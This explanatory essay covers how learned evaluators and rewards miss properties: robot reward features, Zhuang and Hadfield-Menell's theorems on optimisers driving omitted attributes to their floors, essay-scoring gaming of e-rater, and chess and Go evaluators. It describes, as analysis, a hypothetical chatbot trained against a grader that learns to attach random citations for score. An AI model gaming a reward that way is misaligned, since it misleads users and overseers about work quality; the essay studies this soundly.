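The researchers taught six features this way. Four traces were enough for a network to learn distance from the table or closeness to the laptop well. A feature that penalised passing between two objects needed more, and with ten traces the network learned only its general shape. Because positions and orientations were spuriously correlated in the data, the networks had difficulty learning from both together, so the researchers trained each network on only one kind of input.

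They then compared the method with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. The network received the robot's existing features and the raw state, which was 27 position coordinates for the robot's joints and nearby objects. In each of three tasks, the robot lacked one relevant feature. Rewards built with feature traces were closer to the correct reward at every amount of data tested and led to better paths. The network's error did not fall steadily as it received more demonstrations, even though an average demonstration contained about twice as many states as an average trace.

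In these tests, people who knew the method supplied the traces. For their 2022 paper, Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 people with technical backgrounds but no experience of the method. These participants taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. The learned features were far more accurate than untrained networks. They were not significantly worse than features taught by the researchers (p = 0.096), though a study of this size could easily miss a real difference. The researchers also had people teach every feature from scratch. Feature traces usually led to better rewards than learning from the raw state, but the results were less clear with the novices' features.

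The method requires a person who can notice that the robot's behaviour is wrong, work out which property it is ignoring, and move the arm from a state with a lot of that property to one with little. Bobu and colleagues think it fair to assume that people who have just corrected a robot know what they were correcting. Distance from a laptop is easy to demonstrate, but slowing down near fragile objects is harder, and properties that change abruptly are cumbersome to teach. The robot also can't learn to avoid a laptop from any number of traces if it doesn't receive the laptop's position as input.

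### Learning a feature from choices

A person can also help a robot learn a new feature without knowing what the feature is. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues showed 15 licensed drivers pairs of simulated drives and asked which they preferred. The reward began with four hand-written features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading along the road and avoiding collisions. The researchers added a fifth, computed by a small neural network, and used each driver's choices to train the network and the feature weights together.

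Each driver made 100 choices for training and validation and another 75 for testing. Adding the learned feature improved test accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-written features already predicted best. Adding more learned features did not improve accuracy significantly.

The drivers only had to know which drive they preferred, which is far less than feature traces require. But the learned feature has no name, so Katz and colleagues had to plot its values to find out what it measured. For one driver, it peaked when the car pointed straight down the road and fell quickly as the heading changed, while the hand-written heading feature fell gradually. The network's inputs were the car's lateral position, heading, speed and distance from the other car, which the hand-written features already largely covered. Some of the improvement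 may therefore have come from reshaping existing features, which fixes an overly simple scoring rule rather than adding a missing property.

The test also doesn't show what happens when a listed feature stops correlating with a missing property. In both training and testing, a planner had optimised the drives for some weighting of the hand-written features, so a correlation in the training drives probably held in the test drives too.

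### Asking about features that the teaching neglected

Newer work deals with features that are in the robot's feature set but that a person taught badly. People can't attend to everything at once, so someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may carefully avoid a laptop but pay little attention to how close the cup comes to a bystander. The weight the robot learns for that distance then depends on whatever the distance happened to correlate with in the demonstrations.

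Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start with a list of candidate features, which can come from a designer, earlier learning or a language model given a description of the task. A language model identifies the features that are irrelevant to the task, and an existing method uses the demonstrations to sort the rest into well-taught and neglected ones. The robot keeps its weight estimates for the well-taught features, discards those for the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then shows the person two paths at a time and asks which is better, choosing the pair for which the answer should be most informative about the weights. Most questions concern neglected features because most of the remaining uncertainty is about their weights.

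The robot can also explain what it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on it. In simulation, starting from the corrected estimates gave results up to 30.8% better than standard question selection, with most of the advantage in the early questions. In a user study, the corrected estimates and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together.

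The robot notices and names the problem so the person doesn't have to, but it can name only features already on the list. The method can also preserve a misattribution. If people consistently avoid the laptop because it sits next to a bystander, and the list has no feature for the bystander, the robot may treat the laptop as well-taught. It would then keep the weight it wrongly gave the laptop and have little reason to ask about it.

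Explanations carry a similar risk. After giving an explanation, the robot interprets the person's answer as if they had considered only the features it mentioned. If the person also considered something else, the robot attributes that factor's influence to the mentioned features, just as least squares does with a missing property. The improvement in the user study suggests that participants mostly followed the instructions.

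### When a short list is the better choice

With little data, an evaluator that uses a short list of features can give better results than one that learns from everything available, even if the list omits something important.

Suppose again that the correct score is a + b with a correlation of 0.8, and that the labels also contain random noise with a variance of 0.2. One evaluator sees only a. Another sees 27 features, including both a and b. If the features are normally distributed and training uses plain least squares on n labels, the expected squared errors on a new label are

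0.56(n − 1)/(n − 2) with one feature

0.2(n − 1)/(n − 28) with 27 features

With 35 labels, the evaluator without b has an error of 0.58, and the evaluator with b has an error of 0.97. The evaluator without b stays ahead up to 42 labels, but with 100 labels its error is 0.57 and the other's is 0.28. Its advantage with few labels depends on the correlation holding in use. If the correlation disappears, the evaluator with b is better from 32 labels onwards.

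Robots that learn from people often have little data, like the evaluator with 35 labels, because demonstrations take effort to give. Bobu and colleagues point out that one demonstration of moving a cup around a laptop could show a preference for avoiding the laptop, but it also fits a preference for upright cups or curved paths. A robot that learns a reward from the raw state needs more data to rule out the wrong explanations, while a robot that already has a feature for distance from the laptop may need only one correction. A short list of features also makes an omission easier to detect, since fewer wrong explanations are available.

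Their experiments support keeping the list of relevant features short more than they support fixing it in advance. The rewards that generalised best came from a robot that started with a short list and added a feature after a person objected to its behaviour.

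## What happens to an unseen property when the score is optimised

An evaluator that is accurate on ordinary inputs can fail once something searches for high-scoring inputs. The two-feature grader gives 0.7 to every answer with 300 words and six citations, because 70% of ordinary answers with those features are sound. Suppose a website collects many ordinary answers and publishes one of the highest-scoring. Because the choice depends only on the features, it can't favour unsound answers over sound ones with the same features. If the published answer has 300 words and six citations, it still has a 70% chance of being sound, so its score is still accurate.

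Suppose instead that developers train a chatbot to raise the score. Finding pages that support a claim takes more work than attaching pages at random, but both earn the same score. If the chatbot learns to attach pages at random, its 300-word answers with six citations may all be unsound, and each still scores 0.7. The grader was accurate because of how people ordinarily write, and the chatbot doesn't write that way.

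### A reward that leaves attributes out

Whether an optimiser gives up an unseen property depends on what it gains by doing so. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this trade. The state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with every one of them. The reward depends on only J of the attributes (J < L) and rises with each of those. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 determines which states s are possible. C increases with every attribute, so attributes compete for limited resources. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The optimiser starts from some initial state and moves through possible states to maximise the reward.

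Under Theorem 1, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor in any final state that this process settles on. If one were above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve a mentioned attribute. That would raise the reward, so the process would not have settled. The argument works however small the gain is. It also works when the reward weighs the mentioned attributes correctly, so the failure doesn't require the shift of weight onto correlated features that occurs in training.

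An attribute at its floor isn't always a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. Theorem 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives a condition under which low enough floors make the result arbitrarily bad. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and utility at least u, ignoring the floors, is compact. Here, that means the set is bounded, so moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. They prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every u, every incomplete reward and every unmentioned attribute, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that full optimisation brings utility down to u or below.

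Compactness is enough because it ensures that, for any utility level u, one of the possible states with utility at least u has the highest reward. If the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough, the optimiser can start from that state, lower the attribute further and spend the resources on a mentioned one. This raises the reward above that of every possible state with utility at least u. An optimiser that gets close enough to the maximum reward must therefore have reached a state with utility below u.

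A pair of attributes shows what the condition excludes. Measure a and b as changes from today's levels, and let them share a fixed budget, a + b ≤ 0. If utility is a + b, raising a by 3 and lowering b by 3 leaves utility at 0. Such trades can go on forever without making the person worse off, so the set of states with a utility of at least 0 is an endless line and the condition fails. Now suppose both attributes have diminishing returns, with

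U = −e^(−a) − e^(−b)

The same trade lowers utility from −2 to about −20, and further trades lower it without limit. Diminishing returns are common in practice, so that condition is plausible. The theorem also requires a low enough floor, which needs checking in each case.

### Four attributes and a shared limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. Revenue is straightforward to measure, engagement and diversity are harder and costlier, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers reward only revenue and engagement.

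Suppose no attribute can fall below 0 and the system starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), with high diversity and well-being. The squares sum to 80, which leaves some resources unused. Suppose also that the optimiser uses those first, then lowers the two unmentioned attributes equally and raises the two mentioned ones equally.

| Stage | Revenue, engagement | Diversity, well-being | Reward | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
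| Start | 2, 2 | 6, 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Unused resources spent | 3.74, 3.74 | 6, 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| Highest utility | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting utility | 7, 7 | 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07, 7.07 | 0, 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The system improves by the designers' own standard for more than half of the increase in reward. It reaches the best possible state, then moves past it. The last 1% of the reward, from 14 to 14.14, lowers utility by 1.86. The reward keeps rising as utility peaks and falls, so the peak can't be identified from the reward alone.

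The reversal comes from what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity, the utility that an attribute adds per unit of resource spent on it. Under this constraint, sensitivity is 1/(2s) for an attribute at level s. At the start, resources spent on revenue add three times as much utility as the same resources spent on diversity. Once revenue has reached 7 and diversity has fallen to 1, resources spent on revenue add a seventh as much as those spent on diversity. The two attributes the designers chose were right for the starting state but became the wrong ones as the levels changed.

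Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report that utility eventually falls below its starting level whichever two attributes the reward includes. With floors of 0, however, whether this happens depends on the starting point. Optimising any pair ends at a utility of 14.14, which is a loss from 16 but a large gain for a system that starts at (2, 2, 2, 2). Adding a third of the four attributes to the reward raises the final utility to 17.3, which is above the starting utility of 16 but still short of 20.

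### When an omission does no harm

The model assumes that lowering any unmentioned attribute frees resources for the mentioned ones. An unmentioned property can be safe when this is false, as when the property helps increase the reward. Drivers rewarded only for parcels delivered still have a reason to keep their brakes working, because a crashed van can't deliver parcels. But the property is protected only to the extent that it affects the reward. A driver whose bonus depends on this month's parcels may skip maintenance that would prevent a breakdown next year.

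A property can also be independent of everything the reward measures. Optimising the reward then puts no pressure on the property, but could still change it by accident. For example, engineers rewarded for a website's speed gain nothing by making its privacy policy harder to read, but they also have no reason to protect its wording, so it could get worse if they rebuild the whole site.

Some properties do compete for resources but need few of them, which protects them only against limited optimisation. Suppose a² + 0.01b² can be at most 100, the reward depends only on a, and b is 6. Reducing b to 0 raises a from 9.98 to 10. By Theorem 1, a full optimiser makes this trade, but an optimiser that stops once the available gain is below 0.1 leaves b at 6.

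A high floor protects a property even against full optimisation, but enforcing the floor requires measuring the property. If diversity and well-being could not fall below 3, the recommendation system would end with revenue and engagement at 6.4 each and a total utility of 18.8. In this example, full optimisation improves on the starting state with any floor above 1 on the two attributes the score omits.

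### Holding attributes still and changing the reward

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies is to let the optimisation depend on the full state, even though the reward covers only part of it. If the optimiser keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the reward equals utility with those values filled in, any gain in reward is an equal gain in utility. In the example, this means stopping at the second row of the table, with a utility of 19.48. However, it is hard to know what to hold fixed. Researchers have tried penalising changes to the overall state of the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably. The two-feature grader can't do it, because it can't detect a change in whether citations support their claims.

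Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is for a person to watch the results and change the reward at regular intervals. This doesn't help against an optimiser that wastes resources, since it could ruin an attribute missing from the reward at once for a tiny gain in reward. The best guarantee against that worst case is to switch the optimiser off immediately. They therefore assume an efficient optimiser, which gives up a missing attribute only when doing so improves the attributes the reward includes.

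They prove that such an optimiser increases utility near the current state if the reward includes the J attributes with the highest sensitivities (Theorem 3). The person can then update which attributes the reward includes as the sensitivities change, as long as the optimiser doesn't move too far between updates. In the recommendation system, utility improves steadily up to (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal.

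Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each update, the reward includes the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the optimiser keeps all the others fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this converges to a best possible state when utility is concave and the constraint is convex, conditions that rule out increasing returns. The proof assumes that someone knows every attribute's sensitivity and can put any attribute into the reward. An evaluator with fixed features doesn't allow this, because retraining its head can't add a missing property to the reward.

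### Objectives that score only outcomes

A trainable feature map would remove that obstacle, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a fixed reward can fail even when it takes the whole outcome into account. They study objectives that score only results, not the actions that led to them, and measure how many bits of information an objective carries about what the designer wants. Under their conditions, a highly capable system needs an impractically large number of bits to be safe. End-to-end training faces the same shortage, because 10,000 pairwise choices supply at most 10,000 bits about the raters' preferences, whichever weights the training adjusts.

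Marklund and colleagues' analysis also explains why weak optimisers can do little damage with a bad objective. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximised the output of an untrained reward network might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They place the threshold for catastrophe between these two levels of performance. In their model, limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

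In the recommendation example, too, the best result comes partway through the optimisation. But Marklund and colleagues assume that pursuing an arbitrary objective to the limit is far worse than doing nothing useful. That assumption is plausible for a system that can reshape its surroundings, but it has little relevance to a program that writes essays, where the worst outcome may be a worthless essay with a high score.

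### Essays written to fool a scoring program

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE graduate admissions test, has used a program called e-rater to score essays since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a redesign that gave the program a small, fixed set of features and allowed one scoring model to cover all the essay questions in a test. The features include errors in grammar, usage and mechanics, and measures of organisation, development, sentence variety and vocabulary. A linear regression sets their weights to predict human readers' scores.

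Many of these features stand in for qualities that are harder to measure. According to *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020), e-rater calculates organisation and development from the number of sections in an essay and their average length. Perelman is a well-known critic of automated scoring, but researchers at ETS have also acknowledged that the features are limited. In *Evaluating the Construct-Coverage of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Quinlan, Higgins and Wolff (2009) cite analyses suggesting that the features capture low-level aspects of quality, and recommend developing measures of content and organisation.

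An early version of e-rater agreed well with human readers on ordinary essays. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, summarise a study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students. On a six-point scale, e-rater's score was within one point of a human reader's 93% of the time, compared with 99% for two human readers.

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited people to fool the e-rater program. The 27 writers included students, professors of linguistics and specialists in writing assessment from ETS. The researchers told them how e-rater worked, including which cue words it looked for. For each question, they asked for one essay that e-rater would score higher than it deserved and one that it would score lower. Two trained readers, who did not know what each writer intended, also scored the essays.

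On the 63 essays, e-rater was within a point of the readers about 65% of the time, while the readers were within a point of each other 92% of the time. The two readers' scores correlated at 0.82, but e-rater's scores correlated with theirs at 0.42 and 0.37. Writers who tried to get an undeserved high score succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts, three times by three points or more. Those who tried to get an undeserved low score succeeded in 10 of 24.

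The most effective trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times, exactly or with a few words changed. Other essays combined faulty logic or rambling with relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. NCTE (2013), a US association of English teachers that opposes machine scoring, reports that the underrated essays included ones with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions. The study shows that e-rater's agreement with human readers on ordinary essays was a poor guide to its scores on essays written with the program in mind. The sample was small, and the writers knew far more about e-rater than most test takers would, so the study doesn't show how often people cheat the program in real tests. Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might score essays inaccurately if a high-stakes test relied on it alone.

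### High scores for nonsense

In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates wrote the BABEL Generator, a program that produces grammatical-looking gibberish from a few keywords. One of its essays includes the claim that "theatre is the most fundamental analysis of human life". Perelman submitted its essays to an ETS practice website for the GRE. Of 38 scored essays, 16 received the top score of 6 and none received less than 4. Fourteen of the 16 had between 950 and 999 words, close to the site's limit of 1,000. These essays come close to the final state in Theorem 1, with the mentioned features high and meaning at its minimum.

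Cahill, Chodorow and Flor of ETS later repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), generating 106,239 such essays for 100 questions from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A 2016 version added features for coherence between sentences, overall grammaticality and the use of source material. It gave many more essays a 3 on three of the tasks, but the scores on a task that involved summarising two sources did not change.

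E-rater's features contained enough information to catch the gibberish, so this failure was not a simple case of collapse. Cahill and colleagues trained a classifier on those features to tell the gibberish from essays that people had written in good faith, and it made no errors on 41,260 test essays. The gibberish used such rare words that its values for vocabulary sophistication did not overlap with those of the real essays. The linear score did not catch it because the score kept rising with vocabulary sophistication, even at extreme values, and the essays used to set its weights provided no evidence against this.

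ETS could then use the classifier to send suspicious essays to a human reader. When Cahill and colleagues ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests, it flagged fewer than 100. Human readers had given all but one of those the lowest score or judged them unscorable.

Perelman objects that the flag addresses a nonexistent problem, since students can't run the generator during a test. But they can memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, and he expects the flag to miss essays that do this in moderation. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that essays with only some nonsense would be harder to identify. Any milder cases missed by a flag trained on extreme ones are still scored by a rule that rewards the same features.

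Small manipulations may not raise a score much. Cahill and colleagues describe an earlier ETS experiment that replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same score. Perelman points out that this changes only ten words in a 200-word essay. The experiment suggests that light editing usually leaves the score unchanged, but it did not test essays planned around the scoring rule from the start.

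To measure something closer to meaning, Cahill and colleagues used word vectors learned from news articles to calculate how related the words in each essay were. On four of the tasks, the most cohesive nonsense was only about as cohesive as the least cohesive real essays. The two groups overlapped considerably on the task that involved summarising sources. Unlike the classifier, this measure adds a property that the original list left out. It covers only part of what was missing, though, because an essay can stay on one subject and still argue badly.

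### What changed in the use of essay scores

ETS changed both what e-rater measures and how it uses the program. In response to the repetition trick, ETS added flags that send repetitive essays directly to human readers. When it introduced e-rater into GRE scoring in 2008, it used the program to check human readers' scores. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, a human reader's score stands if e-rater agrees with it. Otherwise, another person reads the essay, and the reported score comes only from the human readers. A test taker who inflates the e-rater score can at most trigger another human reading.

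Wendler and Bridgeman report that ETS chose this arrangement partly because e-rater gave essays from mainland China much higher scores than human readers did. The gap was more than half a standard deviation, and it did not come from an experiment. ETS researchers whom Perelman quotes suggest that coaching schools may be one cause, because students who memorise long passages can produce fluent text that barely addresses the question, but the cause remains uncertain. Later analysis also found that e-rater was too lenient about grammatical errors and gave too much credit for length, both of which can raise scores even when test takers aren't trying to game the system.

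Language models have since made fluent text available to anyone who can use one during a test. In an article on AI-assisted writing, ETS reports that e-rater scored AI-generated essays higher than human readers did. ETS maintains that generative AI has changed some of the assumptions behind existing scoring systems, and that the result doesn't mean e-rater is flawed. It recommends screening for AI-generated essays before scoring whenever a test forbids AI.

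## Game-playing programs before and after hand-chosen features

Board games test an evaluator more reliably than essay scoring, where human readers disagree. Two versions of a game-playing program can play each other thousands of times under the same rules. Programmers have been revising the features of game evaluators since the 1950s.

Chess programmers measure strength in Elo points, which are the Bradley-Terry model in different units. A lead of d points gives an expected score of

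1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a draw counting as half a win. A player who is 90 points stronger should score about 63%, and one who is 250 points stronger about 81%.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, then at IBM, wrote one of the first programs that learned to play a game. It looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features. The version he described in 1959 used 16 features at a time from a list of 38. As it played, it adjusted their weights and replaced the least useful features with others from the list. A separate feature for the difference in pieces kept a fixed weight because it defined the program's task.

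Samuel's program could choose features from the list but could not invent any. Samuel consulted some of the best checkers players in the world, but they could not put most of what they knew into words. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), he reported that learning had soon approached a plateau, which he blamed on the limits of the list. He had made no progress on getting the program to generate its own features.

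Samuel had more success with another defect, the assumption that the features add up. His earlier remedy was to reduce two features to yes-or-no values and add a new feature for each of their four combinations, which lets a weighted sum compute exclusive-or. But covering all 351 pairs of 27 simple features would take 1,404 new features. Samuel used only a few of these, and he later concluded that pairs were not enough.

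His later remedy was the signature table, which stores a separate value for every combination of a small group of features. One early group contained five features related to control of the centre and the king row, each valued +1, 0 or −1. The table could assign any value to each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations.

A single table for all 27 features would have needed about 10¹⁸ entries, so Samuel arranged small tables in three levels. Nine first-level tables each combined three features and reduced the result to one of five values. Three more tables each combined three of those results, and a last table combined their outputs into the score. This arrangement needed 1,663 entries for each of the six phases into which he divided the game. The three features in a first-level table could interact in any way, but features in different tables could interact only through the coarse results those tables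 produced.

Samuel compared the tables with a weighted sum of the same 27 features on moves from published games between masters. His measure was

C = (L − H) / (L + H)

where L counts the alternatives that the program rated below the master's move, and H counts those that it rated at least as high.

| Master moves analysed | C with weighted sum | C with signature tables |
|---|---|---|
| 336 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
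| 10,762 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 50,294 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 183,877 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

At the end of training, the weighted sum rated about 63% of the alternatives below the master's move, compared with about 74% for the tables. Since both methods used the same features, the improvement came from the scoring rule. The weighted sum did not improve over the last 130,000 moves, while the tables kept improving for longer, partly because each entry needs its own examples.

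The tables still gave the same score to any two positions with the same 27 feature values. But the gap between 0.48 and a perfect 1 doesn't measure how much information the features left out, because many positions have several good moves and the published game shows only one.

Neither method made the program as strong as the best players. In 1965, a version that used the weighted sum lost all four of its games by mail against the world champion, W. F. Hellman, and drew one hurried game against him in person.

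### Backgammon and Go from the raw board

Gerald Tesauro of IBM wrote two backgammon programs with opposite starting points. Neurogammon, which won the 1989 Computer Olympiad, used small neural networks and features based on experts' concepts, such as the strength of a blockade. Tesauro trained it on 400 games he had played against himself, treating each move he chose as the best one. It played at an intermediate human level.

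TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself. After each turn, training moved its evaluations of earlier positions toward its evaluation of the new one, and at the end of the game, toward the actual result. The first version received only the number of checkers each side had at each location. It needed 200,000 games to reach about the same level as Neurogammon. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's expert features to the input.

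| Version | Expert features | Intermediate units | Training games | Depth of search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 (1991) | No | 40 | 200,000 | 1 | About level with Neurogammon |
| 1.0 (1991) | Yes | 80 | 300,000 | 1 | Lost 0.25 points per game to grandmasters over 51 games |
| 2.1 (1993) | Yes | 80 | 1,500,000 | 2 | Lost 0.025 points per game to the expert Bill Robertie over 40 games |
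| 3.0 (1995) | Yes | 80 | 1,500,000 | 3 | An estimated 0.07 to 0.08 points per game better than 2.1 |

The expert features could be computed from the raw board, so adding them could not have separated positions that previously had identical inputs. They gave the network useful combinations that it would otherwise have had to learn. But version 1.0's improvement over version 0.0 can't be credited to the features alone, because it also had twice as many hidden units and 50% more training games. The comparison between versions 2.1 and 3.0 is cleaner because the network size and number of training games stayed the same, but it tests a change in search rather than in features.

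Although TD-Gammon used features chosen by experts, its evaluations could differ from experts' opinions. For three opening rolls, it rated a cautious move above the bolder one that players then considered standard. Tournament players tried the cautious move, and most adopted it within a few years.

Tesauro trained TD-Gammon's network without the backgammon rule that lets a player offer to double the stakes, although this rule affects good play. Formulas outside the network used its estimates of the chances of winning to make doubling decisions, and these decisions were a weak point. In a 100-game match in 1998, TD-Gammon lost to Malcolm Davis by 8 points overall, and it lost 32 points in a single game in which it wrongly doubled.

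When Go programs changed their inputs, the rest of the system changed even more. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, gave its networks hand-made features of each point on the board, such as the number of empty points next to a group of stones. AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, received only the current board position, the previous seven positions and the colour of the player to move. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee.

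AlphaGo Zero reached the highest level in Go without the hand-made features. This doesn't establish that removing them helped, because it also had a deeper network, learned entirely from its own games instead of starting with human ones, and searched differently. DeepMind also still used the rules of Go to choose its inputs. It included previous positions because Go forbids some repetitions of them, so the current stones alone don't determine which moves are legal.

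### Stockfish's two evaluations

Chess provides a more direct comparison because one program, Stockfish, for a time contained both kinds of evaluator. Stockfish is an open-source program that plays better than any human. Until 2020, it scored positions with a formula built from hand-written chess concepts such as mobility and king safety. Its developers tuned the formula on fishtest, a system that plays tens of thousands of games to test each proposed change. Most concepts had one weight for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and the program blended the two according to how much material remained.

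The replacement was an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE, which Yu Nasu invented in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Each input is a yes-or-no fact about one piece and one king, such as "the white king is on g1 and a black knight is on e4". According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the input set in Stockfish 14 had 45,056 such facts for each side, which is 11 kinds of piece (five in each colour, plus one shared by the two kings) times 64 squares for the piece times 64 squares for the king.

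At most 32 of each side's inputs are true at once, because a game has at most 32 pieces. The network's first layer adds up the weights attached to the true inputs. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the weights for its old square and adds those for its new one, which is much faster than recomputing the whole sum. Further layers turn the sums into a score. Stockfish's *nnue architecture* describes one later version in which the first layer produces 3,072 numbers and the next two layers have 15 and 32 units.

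These inputs are fixed features too, because the developers choose them before training. *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks* (Lombardo, 2024) describes such networks as having displaced hand-written evaluation without the need for human knowledge, but the thesis is about which inputs to choose. Unlike the earlier short list of concepts, which left out much of what was on the board, the new inputs together determine where every piece stands.

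The two evaluators competed inside the same program in August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports that the network won by 92.8 Elo points over 60,000 games, and by 89.5 over 40,000 games with more time and more processor threads. Both sides had equal time, so the network won despite examining fewer positions, since it took longer to score each one. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* gives its search speed as half that of the older program.

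*Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation, gives a much larger figure, with the old evaluation about 250 points behind the network. By then, the developers had left the old evaluation unchanged for several releases while they improved the network, so the gap includes years of better training and tuning that only the network received.

Even the 2020 tests, which kept the rest of the program the same, changed more than the features. The network also had a more flexible scoring rule and was trained differently. Developers had tuned the old formula through test games, whereas the network learned from scores that a program had produced by searching millions of positions to a moderate depth. These tests don't show how well a neural network would have done with the old features, or a weighted sum with the new inputs.

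The old evaluation was removed slightly before August 2023, the date given in the documentation. On 13 July, Next Chess Move's log of test versions, *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023), already listed a clean-up that followed the removal. Stockfish 16.1 was the first official release without the old evaluation.

By the time Stockfish removed its old evaluation formula, the program used it only in positions where one side was so far ahead in material that speed mattered more than accuracy. *Remove classical evaluation*, the note that accompanied the change, reports three tests of 100,000 games each, in which removing the formula lowered the program's rating by 1.7 to 2.4 Elo points. The old code made up roughly a quarter of the program.

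### Castling, repetition and the fifty-move rule

Some of what matters in chess depends on earlier moves as well as the current positions of the pieces. A king that has moved and returned to its original square can no longer castle, even though the board looks as if it had never moved. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, or when the same position occurs for the third time. In 2023, Stockfish's wiki described the inputs to the engine's network as piece positions only, which leaves out all of this history.

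This is a real case of collapse, because the network can't distinguish two positions that have the same pieces on the same squares but differ in whether White can castle. Stockfish keeps track of the missing facts outside the network. Its search considers castling only where it is legal, and it scores a branch as a draw when a position repeats or the fifty-move count runs out. For example, the notes for Stockfish 18 list a fix for a rare fault in detecting repetitions among the improvements to search.

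This works best when the missing fact matters soon. If White can castle on the next move, the search reaches the position after castling, and the network can score that position directly. If the players have made 49 moves without a capture or pawn move, a short search finds the draw. After 20 such moves, the draw may be too far away for the search to reach, but it could still prevent a slow win. Stockfish therefore also moves the network's score closer to zero as the count of these moves rises. The adjustment is crude because it depends on the count, not on how long the win would take.

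A network can also receive these facts directly. The inputs to AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for chess, shogi and Go, include castling rights, repetitions and the number of moves without progress. So leaving them out of Stockfish's network is a design choice, and the program works well because another part of it has this information.

### Features that add no information

Chess programs have also improved when developers added features that the network could, in principle, have computed itself. Stockfish 18 added "Threat Inputs", which indicate the pieces under threat. The piece positions already determine this, but detecting that a rook threatens a queen, for example, requires combining the squares of both pieces with the fact that every square between them is empty. Each of the older inputs describes only one piece and a king, so later layers had to learn all these combinations.

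Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over Stockfish 17, but it also changed the search and the training, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the threat inputs. Stockfish 19 removed redundant threat features and added features for pairs of pawns. Its gain of up to 44 points is likewise for the whole release, not for the feature changes alone. Developers had kept the hand-written evaluation until 2023 partly because they thought it might supply further inputs to the network, but they had not made this work by then.

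The model card for *sable chess net*, a much smaller project whose network has only 32 intermediate units, offers a cleaner comparison. It compares two sets of inputs using the same network size, training method and data. One set has 768 inputs for the pieces and their squares. The other adds 166 hand-made inputs for concepts such as mobility, passed pawns and the shelter around the king.

Both networks learned to copy the scores of a stronger evaluator. The extra inputs cut the average error from 90.3 to 79.8 hundredths of a pawn and the mean squared error by about 35%. They also helped more than making the network four times as wide. These results come from one developer's tests on a tiny network, and they measure accuracy rather than playing strength. But this comparison changes only the inputs, unlike the famous ones.

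AlphaVile, a chess program in the style of AlphaZero, suggests that hand-chosen features can help large networks as well as tiny ones, though large networks might benefit less because they have more capacity to learn such concepts. Its developers improved a deep network by adding inputs, most of which could be computed from the board. They also changed the training objective, and their largest reported gain combines both changes.

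Real programs have limited data, a limited number of units and a fraction of a second per move. Features that already combine simpler inputs leave more of all three for whatever the program still has to learn. An improvement from a new feature is therefore weak evidence that the old features lacked information.

### How search makes up for a weak evaluator

Samuel's program, TD-Gammon and Stockfish all choose moves by looking ahead, so a weakness in the evaluator doesn't pass straight into their play. To see why, let s₀(x) = g(φ(x)) be the evaluator's score of position x for the player about to move. A search of depth d gives

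s_d(x) = the highest value of −s_(d−1)(x′) over all legal moves

where x′ is the position after the move. The minus sign is there because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

The legal moves depend on the full position x, not just on its features, so a search can give different scores to two positions that the evaluator must score equally. Suppose an evaluator counts only material. In one position, a knight can attack the king and a rook at once, and in another with the same material it can't. The evaluator scores both equally. A search three moves deep, counting each player's moves separately, finds the knight's attack, the king's escape and the capture of the rook, so it scores the first position higher by the value of a rook.

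Samuel noted that the further a program looks ahead, the less its evaluator's quality matters. If it could search every line to the end of the game, it would need to recognise only wins, draws and losses. He also suggested that machines might need to examine more alternatives than people do to compensate for evaluating positions less well.

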